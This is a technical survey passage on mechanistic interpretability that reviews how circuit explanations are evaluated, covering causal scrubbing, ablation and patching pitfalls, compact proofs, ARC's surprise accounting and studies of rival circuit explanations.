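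Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later said he still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available, but that the work's main contribution was its negative results, which had led the team to abandon interpretability. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, or would. Another participant took him to mean explanations that a person can fully understand, which leaves open whether a bare list of components could be faithful.

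Others disagreed with parts of this. One commenter worried that causal scrubbing was too strict a test of what counts as a real circuit. Another pointed out that explanations of several toy models had held up well, including one for modular addition.

The scores are most useful for comparisons within one experiment. The fall from 79% and 90% to 35% is good evidence that the standard account of induction left out interactions between the claims. But B scored 67% under a false explanation, so a middling score means little by itself. A poor score could come from one serious mistake or many small omissions.

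### The IOI circuit under other tests

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to get their 87% figure. They kept the circuit's heads at the token positions where those heads act, and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Variengien, who had worked on the original circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing. When the MLP layers could pass on information along every path in the circuit, the model kept 50% of its logit difference. When only direct connections between the circuit's heads were allowed, apart from some specified inputs, it kept 22%.

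Variengien gives two reasons for the lower scores. Resampling is more destructive than averaging here, and causal scrubbing tests paths, whereas the original experiment tested whole heads. In the original experiment, the name movers could still read the induction heads' output directly. The circuit contains no such connection, and causal scrubbing removes it. Variengien concluded that the explanation was not as good as he had thought, though the results did not make him seriously doubt its main claims. He suspected that many other paths matter and have no short description. The results also varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first experiment and 64 in the second.

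Miller and colleagues varied the choices more systematically. They found that each of the seven earlier circuit studies they reviewed had used a different combination of choices, and they recalculated the IOI circuit's score under several combinations.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | much higher |
| Resample instead of averaging | lower |
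| Ignore the token positions in the circuit | lower |
| Average over more sentences | higher |
| Use prompts where the names come in the order BABA instead of ABBA | higher |
| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | much higher |

The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' description ablates edges and takes token positions into account. Its median score was well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, which would be odd if the circuit accurately described how the model works.

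The last row differs only in the arithmetic. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit has differences of 3 and 1. The circuit's average difference is 98% of the model's. Calculating a percentage for each prompt instead gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 540%. Some real prompts gave scores of tens of thousands of per cent, and scores differed widely even among typical prompts. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

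Some of these differences arise because the tests measure different things. For example, Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a short program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that were "x". One connection carries only position information, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves that information and zero ablation destroys it, so the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

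The choice of ablation also determines what an IOI circuit has to explain. With zero ablation, the circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while ablation with averages from similar sentences tests only how the model picks the right name. Different tests give the same circuit scores of 22%, 87% and over 100%, so a score means little by itself. Researchers need to state which test they used and why it fits their claim.

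### Ablating one head at a time

Even the simplest ablation can be implemented incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined zero ablation of single heads in GPT-2 small and found a mistake in existing code. Each of the 12 heads in a layer computes 64 numbers. The layer joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies it by the output matrix, which gives another 768 numbers. Removing one head requires setting its 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. The faulty code set numbers to zero after the multiplication, when each one could already contain contributions from all 12 heads.

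Huang compared both versions on a copying task. The model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. The two versions' estimates of how much each head mattered were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

Huang measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change on both tasks even when accuracy does not. GPT-2 small was right 99.5% of the time on the copying task, where a head could matter without changing the top answer. It was never right on the arithmetic task, so its accuracy there could not fall any further.

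With the correct ablation, Huang chose five heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, equivalent to cutting its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen five. None of the 1,000 sets in either comparison had as large an average effect as the chosen five.

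But these heads might matter to almost anything the model does, so Huang subtracted each head's effect on the arithmetic task. The chosen heads' advantage then became much less certain. About 8% of random sets did at least as well, and 27% did in a larger repeat of the experiment. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the chosen heads passed this test.

None of the five heads with the largest single effects is among the four that Wang and colleagues identified as induction heads, even though induction heads copy repeated sequences. Four of the five are in the first two layers. One possible reason is that other induction heads can compensate when one is missing, whereas much of the model depends on its earliest layers. Whatever the reason, ranking heads by their single effects does not reliably identify the ones that carry out the described mechanism.

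### The subspace patching illusion

When a variable is spread across several units, researchers often patch only the direction in activation space that represents it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce the predicted change in the network's answer by activating a pathway the network does not normally use.

To see how, take the version of network B with a spare third unit and add a fourth unit that is 0 on every input but has an output weight of 2:

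$$h=(a,\ b+c,\ a+b,\ 0),\qquad y=h_1+h_2+2h_4.$$

The third unit is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The fourth is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but never varies. Now we patch along the diagonal between them, the direction $v=(0,0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+v\,v^\top(h'-h).$$

For the base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), the hidden values are (1, 5, 3, 0) and (4, 12, 9, 0). The third unit's values differ by 6. The patch adds 3 to both the third and the fourth unit of the base, which gives (1, 5, 6, 3) and an output of 12. This matches the prediction of "add a and b, then add c", as does the patched output for every other pair.

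The patch reads the difference from the disconnected unit and writes it into the dormant one. A rotation can make the false description pass only because the dormant unit is there. One warning sign is that patching part of the activation has more effect than replacing both units completely, which gives (1, 5, 9, 0) and leaves the output at 6.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In an MLP layer on the IOI task, patching a single trained direction changed the model's preference much more than patching the whole layer. The layer has 3,072 hidden units and writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on what it writes. Removing the part of the trained direction in those dimensions eliminated most of the effect. They also found a direction that passed their checks, at the point where the S-inhibition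 heads write their signal, so they did not reject subspace patching altogether.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the diagnosis in a 2024 reply. They argued that the check can reject explanations Makelov and colleagues would accept, because sensible explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They blamed the illusions found in practice on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions.

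The rotated version of network A illustrates the first objection. Its output copies the first of its two units and ignores the second. Patching along the diagonal correctly turned (6, 0) into (12, 6). If we remove the second unit's component from the direction because the output ignores it, we patch only the first unit, which becomes 16 instead of 12, and a correct explanation fails the test.

So we need to check whether the part of a direction that drives the output also varies on ordinary inputs, not just whether the direction has a disconnected part. The part that drives the output does vary in the rotated network, because the first unit takes different values for different sums, but not in the four-unit network, where the fourth unit is always 0. Trained networks will contain less clear cases, where a direction varies a little on ordinary inputs and a patch changes it much more.

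### What interventions reveal about weights

A patched network still runs on its own weights, so if a patch changes the answer, those weights must contain some path from the patched activation to the output. For example, the fourth unit has an output weight of 2, which would affect the output if anything activated that unit. But the patch does not show that ordinary inputs use this path, and the zeros in the unit's incoming weights show that they don't.

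Interventions can also miss weights that do matter. Let $W$ be a layer's weight matrix, and let $X$ contain every vector that the layer receives during the tests, in both normal and patched runs. For any matrix $D$ with

$$Dx=0\quad\text{for every }x\in X,$$

replacing $W$ with $W+D$ would leave every result unchanged. Suppose again that $b$ is 0 in all the data, and change A's first unit from $a+b$ to $a+8b$. Every ablation, patch and scrub that draws its activations from these data gives the same result as before. The first time $b$ is 1, the network's answer is wrong by 7.

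Testing on more varied inputs leaves fewer possibilities for $D$. If the vectors in $X$ span the layer's input space, $D$ must be zero, and the tests determine everything the layer computes. This is feasible for a layer with three inputs, but it would not by itself determine what a whole network does, because later nonlinear functions can behave differently on combinations of activations that the tests never produced. To rule out such differences, a researcher has to derive from the weights what the network can do on untested inputs.

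## Turning an explanation into a proof or a bound

The simplest way to determine what a network does on every input is to run it on all of them. Networks A and B, which add three digits, have only 1,000 possible inputs, but most networks have far too many to test this way. A correct account of the weights should reduce the computation needed. For example, if a network ignores the order of its inputs, we need to check only one ordering of each set.

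Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, test an explanation by using it to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, such as "right on at least 95% of inputs". They also record how much computation the proof takes. A good explanation should give a short proof and a bound close to the true accuracy.

The proof assumes that the parts of the network the explanation leaves out take the values that would most reduce the network's performance. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. The bound is therefore valid even if the explanation is false, but a false explanation should make it weak.

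Suppose we explain both A and B by saying that the first hidden unit holds $a+b$ and the second holds $c$. This is exactly right for A, so the bound is 100%. In B, the first unit is too low by $b$ and the second is too high by $b$. These errors always cancel, but the explanation doesn't include that fact. A proof based on it must therefore allow each error to take any value from 0 to 9 independently, so it can't certify any answer and the bound is 0%. Under causal scrubbing, the same false explanation recovered 67% of B's performance.

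But a tight bound supports an explanation only if the proof relies on that explanation. Multiplying B's two weight matrices also proves that B is always right, but that proof doesn't depend on what the hidden units hold.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP layers and about 8,300 parameters. On average the models are right 99.92% of the time.

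The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The weights fit this well. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence, which supplies the query. The largest singular value of the expanded QK matrix is about 620 times the second largest, so a single direction, corresponding to the size of the number, accounts for nearly all of the matrix. In the expanded OV matrix, each number raises its own logit more than any other logit, except for about seven of the smallest numbers.

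Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. The brute-force proof uses none of it and runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences.

The cubic proof uses the fact that a head's output is a weighted average of what it reads. To cover the sequence (10, 20, 50, 30), the proof checks simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value, such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30). If the model is right on all of these, even with the least favourable ordering, it is also right on the original. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers.

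The other 100 strategies avoid even that. Numbers well below the largest receive little attention, so these proofs group them and assume the group's worst copying error. They also assume the worst case for the *direct path*, the last number's own effect on the logits. Some also replace a matrix with a simpler one and add a bound on the resulting error.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
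|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention matrix | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention matrix and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path with a cruder error limit | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force and gives up less than five percentage points. The next saving, a factor of 16, costs another 25 points. (The simplified matrices don't save much here, but their cost grows more slowly in larger models.)

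Gross and colleagues also counted how many values each proof leaves to measurement. Brute force leaves $2^{30}$, one output score for each of the 64 numbers on each of the $2^{24}$ sequences. The cubic proof leaves about $2^{14}$, and the sub-cubic ones leave between $2^{12}$ and $2^{13}$. The shorter proofs therefore generally assume more about how the model works.

Comparing models under the same type of proof gives better evidence that the bounds reflect the truth of an explanation. Models had tighter bounds when their attention matrix was closer to having a single direction, as the explanation claims. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness explained 41% of the variation in tightness between models.

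### Why small errors loosen the bound

Suppose a network's answer depends on 100 unexplained terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01, and the right answer leads by 0.5 without them. If the signs are unrelated, the terms usually add up to about 0.1 in either direction, and the network is almost never wrong. But without any facts about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of −1, so it can't certify the answer.

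The same thing happens when errors pass through several matrices. Simplifying the finished attention matrix causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices that are multiplied to produce it, and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless. Multiplying out the full matrices avoids the problem, but the proof was supposed to save that computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why the errors stay small.

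We can recover some of the loss by understanding what the components depend on. Say two components depend on the same number $y$. When $y$ is 1, the first contributes 10 and the second between −1 and 1. When $y$ is 2, the first contributes 0 and the second between 9 and 11. Their sum is always at least 9. Taking the worst case of each component separately gives a bound of 0 + (−1) = −1, even though those two values can't occur together. But if we know that the second component depends mainly on $y$, we can move its average for each $y$ into the first component. The first component is then always 10, what's left of the second is at least −1, and the bound is 9 again. Without this trick, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

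### Certifying a circuit near particular inputs

Another way to keep a proof manageable is to make a claim about fewer inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that a circuit agrees with its network throughout a small region around each of a set of images. If $f_G$ is the network, $f_C$ is the circuit with everything else fixed (at zero in their experiments), and $x_j$ is one of the images, the guarantee is

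$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta\quad\text{for every }z\text{ with }\lVert z-x_j\rVert\le\epsilon.$$

One way to check a circuit explanation is to join the network and a copy of the circuit into a larger network with a shared input. A *verifier*, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over a region of inputs, then bounds the difference between the original network's outputs and the circuit's.

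They compared two versions of a search that removes components one at a time. One tests each removal on sampled inputs, and the other requires a certificate. The components are neurons for the handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other images.

| Images | Average size, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
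| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a second. The certified circuits hold across the region by construction, so the informative result is how often the others fail despite being only slightly smaller.

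A second certificate covers the choice of ablation. It requires the circuit to stay close to the network when the other components take any values they could produce together on some input in a chosen region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this condition.

Removing components one at a time can stop too early. If two components' effects cancel, each looks necessary when tested alone, even if both could be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that this procedure can't miss such a removable group if the circuit has to pass both certificates and two conditions hold. The patching region must include the input region, and the network must be able to produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. The second condition is hard to meet because components usually depend on the same input and can't vary independently.

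These certificates show that the chosen parts of the network are enough to reproduce its output near particular images, but they don't show what those parts compute. The experiments used benchmark networks from verification research, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, thinks provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that a lack of structure is too hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but it is the natural guess because no known pattern favours any digit.

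ARC's *heuristic explanations* treat the parts of a network as unrelated unless someone points out a relation. They give a best estimate instead of a guaranteed bound, and new information can overturn it. For the 100 small terms above, the estimated total would be near 0. ARC applied them to the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, and the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from the compact proofs.

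To judge such an explanation, ARC adds up two kinds of surprise, measured in bits:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation}.$$

An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so correctly guessing a coin flip counts as one bit. The first term counts the facts that had to be true for the explanation to hold, including any fitted parameters. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

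Take the logical circuit "(p AND q) OR (NOT p OR NOT q)", which is true for all four combinations of p and q. Without an explanation, each of the four outputs could have been true or false, so the total is 4 bits. The explanation is that the second half of the circuit is the negation of the first, and a statement or its negation is always true. This relies on five facts that could each have been otherwise:

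1. The last gate is an OR.
2. One half uses AND where the other uses OR.
3. Only one half negates p.
4. Only one half negates q.
5. The last gate treats both halves alike, with no NOT in front of just one of them.

The explanation leaves nothing unexplained, so its total is 5 bits. For a circuit this small, listing the answers takes fewer bits, but with $n$ inputs the list takes $2^n$ bits and the explanation only $3n-1$. ARC works through a circuit of the same kind with eight inputs.

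| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In the second row, an OR gate is true for three-quarters of random inputs, which leaves $256\log_2(1/0.75)$ bits. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation and saves barely more than that, even though the full answer needs it. A correct partial explanation can therefore look almost worthless.

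ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation, in bits, that went into selecting the network. A list of answers can be a good enough explanation for a network that has only memorised facts, as long as no explanation with less surprise exists. An explanation that relies on the reversible maps that aligned algorithms with untrained models would have high total surprise, because the maps' fitted parameters add to it.

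### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC has since applied this standard to very small trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC focused on the ones that output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

The smallest of the three networks described in detail has 10 parameters and compares two numbers, with an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Its output depends on the difference between two scores, which follows a different linear rule in each of six regions. ARC's explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for which coefficient is larger in four of the regions, and 22 for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two. The calculation predicts the error rate almost exactly, and ARC considers the network fully understood. Checking every region wouldn't work for much deeper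 networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for a network with 32 parameters and 98.5% accuracy, and believes it more or less fully understands that network. It has not reached that level of understanding with a third network, which takes ten numbers as input and has 432 parameters and 95.3% accuracy.

Some of this network's 16 neurons have clear roles. One approximately holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Another holds how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. Others hold the maximum with one recent number left out, minus the latest number. These are useful because the second largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to write weights for a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time.

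However, only five of the trained network's 16 neurons have connections sparse enough to describe in this way, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the hand-written network. It had also ignored approximation errors that matter more in the more complex neurons. As with the hand-written curve detectors, the success of the new weights does not show that the trained network works the same way.

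### Estimating behaviour without running the network

ARC now also judges its methods more practically, by whether they can estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how structure could help. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is $10^{-18}$. Estimating that probability directly would take around $10^{18}$ samples, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

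ARC expects such an explanation to be a formal object that an algorithm uses to make the estimate. It may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC also requires it to support accurate estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network, so that it can't simply contain the answer written down in advance.

In 2026 ARC achieved this for wide MLPs with random weights. Its algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how averages, variances and higher-order correlations change from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives the theory and the experiments. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the time the algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy grows more slowly with the network's width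 than the time sampling needs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often still took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not optimised the code for real hardware.

The method relies on the weights being random. Training can make specific higher-order correlations important, and the algorithm does not track those. ARC announced a public contest to improve these estimates, and wrote in the announcement that its methods break down as networks get deeper and that even tiny trained networks are hard.

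### How much results on toy networks show

The obvious objection is that these methods cannot check the explanations people care about. Gross and colleagues' models have no MLP layers or layer normalisation, and have thousands of times fewer parameters than GPT-2 small. The proofs also led to no qualitatively new insights about the models.

But these small cases exposed gaps in the explanations that the usual tests would have missed. For the models that find the largest number, every proof that used the whole explanation guaranteed far less than the models' true accuracy. Yet deleting the position-dependent part of attention had barely changed that accuracy, and the explanation looked complete by ordinary standards. In the 432-parameter network, a plausible account of several neurons was not enough to estimate accuracy. If explanations fall short on networks this small, a good average score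 for an explanation of GPT-2 small is weak evidence that it leaves out nothing important.

I find this reply convincing as a criticism of average scores, but it does not give us a way to check large models.

A loose bound is also ambiguous, because it can come from a false claim or from harmless noise that nobody can describe briefly. For the models that find the largest number, noise is the more likely cause. ARC's estimate, which roughly followed the cubic proof but approximated the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case, came much closer to the true accuracy. Bounds are easier to interpret when they compare rival explanations of the same network, as researchers have since done for networks trained on group multiplication.

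## How well the tests separate true explanations from false ones

Most of the tests described so far can pass a false explanation, as network B and the untrained models showed. But researchers constructed those cases to expose a weakness, so we can't use them to estimate how often a test accepts a false explanation in practice. To find out, researchers can study networks small enough that they can list and test every candidate explanation, or networks whose mechanism somebody fixed in advance.

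### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained small MLPs to compute logic gates. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit by itself, kept the ones that made no errors, and looked for ways to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. Starting from the algorithm, they took logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent a formula's intermediate steps with a perfect patching score.

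The first search found 85 error-free circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The second search covered only two formulas, tried by hand, and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each formula. The searches were then repeated on many more networks.

| | Starting from circuits | Starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| XOR example | 85 circuits, 535.8 readings each | 2 formulas, 159 alignments in total |
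| Average network, standard set-up | 52.3 circuits, 2,270 readings each | 2.70 formulas, 2.84 alignments each |
| Median total, 2 neurons per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median total, 5 neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The circuit counts are too low because the larger searches skipped the densest circuits and never assigned a gate to a group of neurons.

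Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. Training to a lower error made little difference. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger MLP to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so any valid circuit through the earlier layers could continue in at least that many ways.

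A two-input gate has only four possible input combinations and 16 patching pairs. The searches could cover all of them, so more data would not have helped. But the tests are also easy to pass, because the answer is a single bit and a wrong alignment has only 16 chances to fail. A realistic task offers many more chances, but it also involves a larger network and many more candidates. The result on handwritten digits suggests that the extra inputs don't remove the problem, at least for circuits.

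### One mechanism under several names

Many of these explanations may describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail or in different words. Philosophers of science accept that a phenomenon can have several good explanations when they serve different purposes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tries to exclude such cases by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation. It counts two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

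The appendix lists every alignment for one XOR network, which lets us check whether the alternatives are really incompatible. Four of 56 formulas fit.

| Formula for "A XOR B" | Perfect alignments |
|---|---|
| (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B) | 2 |
| NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)) | 2 |
| the second formula, AND (A OR B) | 4 |
| NOT (((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)) OR NOT (A OR B)) | 4 |

The first two formulas use the same neurons and differ only in which activation of one neuron we call true, so that neuron stands for "NOT (A AND B)" in the first and "A AND B" in the second. The last two are related in the same way, and both redundantly check "A OR B" again after computing XOR. If we ignore the relabelling, the 12 alignments reduce to six. These differ mostly in which neurons they use, because either of two first-layer neurons can stand for "A OR B" and either of two second-layer neurons can stand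 for the result.

The appendix's 24 readings of one circuit also disagree about what a particular first-layer neuron computes. Half call it a NAND gate, which is true unless both inputs are true, and half call it a NOR gate, which is true only if both inputs are false. Both labels fit because the neuron's activation falls with each additional true input, which is a more precise description than either label. A cut-off of −0.003 separates the lowest of the three activation levels from the other two and gives NAND, while a cut-off of 0.321 separates the highest level and gives NOR.

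So the reply is partly right, because some of the very large counts come from forcing true-or-false labels onto a graded quantity. But the tests didn't reveal this. A researcher who found only the NAND reading would have seen a perfect score, and would have been wrong to treat the neuron's middle and highest values as equivalent. Other rival explanations can't be reconciled at any level of detail. Network B adds $b$ to $c$ before it adds $a$, so no finer description of B will make "add $a$ and $b$ first" true.

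This suggests two checks for rival explanations. Researchers can test whether both follow from a single, more detailed description, and whether each still works in the conditions under which they found its rival. The second check is practical in language models.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, applied it to a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model is given a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. They searched for circuits with ACDC, an automated method that removes a connection if doing so changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. Three searches per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

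Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits from two searches within the same word-frequency band overlapped by only 38%, so the 37% overlap between circuits from different bands does not by itself show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. The difference is statistically reliable but tiny compared with the variation between repeated searches.

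To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, added those found for only one band, and measured how much performance improved on that band and on the others. If the added connections were specialised for that band, performance should have improved only there. In the largest model, the average improvement on the other conditions was 97% as large as on the band itself, and in the smallest it was 81%. Connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Of the connections between previous-token heads and induction heads, the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described, 85–100% appeared in all five conditions.

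Finding no differences is weak evidence that none exist unless the test can detect them. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a token from the prompt when given one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from memory when given the other. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit comparison detected the difference in all six.

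The test still cannot reliably detect advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and it did not cover specialisation at particular token positions or inside a component. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were right 92% of the time on common ones, but circuits found on common words were right only 72% of the time on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the circuits for common words. In a second task, on subject–verb agreement, most models did not show this imbalance, but the circuits again looked different and transferred well.

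The "one mechanism" reply holds up well here, but it undermines claims about individual connections. Many of the connections in a published diagram from a single ACDC run would be missing from a second run. Keeping only the connections found in most runs gives a more stable result. Researchers in many studies would not notice the problem, because they keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit. This more permissive test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

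### Two accounts of addition

Explanations of how language models add numbers disagree about more than connections. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argued that models use a "bag of heuristics". In this account, many neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as an operand within a certain range, and raise the logits of answers that fit. The right answer receives the most total support, and the model uses no general procedure for addition.

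Kantamneni and Tegmark reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion in 2025, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that models represent a number $a$ partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, through terms such as

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\quad\text{and}\quad\sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\qquad T=2,5,10,100.$$

The circle with $T=10$, for example, records the last digit. Together these terms trace a kind of helix. The model combines the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$ and reads the answer from it. Both papers studied GPT-J, among other models, and supported their account with interventions.

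The two accounts can describe the same neuron. Suppose its activation follows

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-7)}{10}.$$

This is a wave with a period of 10, which fits the trigonometric account. It peaks when the sum ends in 7, so someone listing heuristics would call it a detector for sums that end in 7. For 26 + 31, this neuron would support 47, 57 and 67, and another neuron that responds to sums in the fifties would help to select 57. The two accounts are therefore compatible at the point where neurons write to the logits, but the wave is the more detailed description because it also describes how the neuron responds to sums that end in 6 or 8.

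The two accounts disagree about the earlier steps. In the trigonometric account, the model builds a helix for $a+b$ from the two inputs, and many later neurons use it. A bag of heuristics doesn't need this intermediate quantity, since some of its neurons could respond directly to particular combinations of inputs. Patching can test the difference by moving only the helix for $a+b$ from one prompt to a second. If the trigonometric account is right, the second prompt's answer should change entirely to the first prompt's sum. If some heuristics take their information from elsewhere, they should continue to support the old answer. A partial change would mean that the model uses both, which seems quite possible for a system that learned addition from ordinary text. A high average score for either account would not rule out the other.

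### What it costs to settle a claim

A test that can distinguish two explanations still needs enough trials to do so. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many, based on how much information each trial gives against the closest alternative that would make the claim false. If the available trials can't distinguish the claim from that alternative, no number of them will settle the claim, as with input–output tests of networks A and B.

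He and colleagues built a noisy example of the same problem using a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a simple chain without feedback. Both give the same outputs with the same probabilities at the moment of measurement, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one after about 17 trials.

Their claims about circuits take the form "some set of at most $k$ heads carries the answer". A set carries the answer if patching its heads from a second prompt makes the model give the second prompt's answer more often than a threshold $\tau$. If the best set succeeds at a rate of $\tau+\Delta$, and we accept a probability $\alpha$ of asserting a false claim, the expected number of trials is at least

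$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\tau+\Delta,\ \tau)}\approx\frac{2\tau(1-\tau)\ln(1/\alpha)}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here kl is the KL divergence between a Bernoulli distribution with the first success rate and one with the second. The approximation holds when $\Delta$ is small, so halving a small $\Delta$ quadruples the number of samples needed. The results for one recurrent network followed this pattern with $\tau=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.05$.

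| Gap above the 90% threshold | Minimum trials in theory | Median trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 1 point | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.5 points | 21,200 | 83,700 |

He and colleagues trained 30 such networks, with six hidden units each, to track whether they had seen an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were always right. At the 90% threshold, two units were enough to carry the answer in ten networks, three were enough in nineteen, and four were enough in the last.

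They then studied the IOI task in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. In each model, they picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and patched all 16,384 combinations of them at the last token on 2,048 prompt pairs.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% | Median trials to establish its size limit |
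|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 | 528 |
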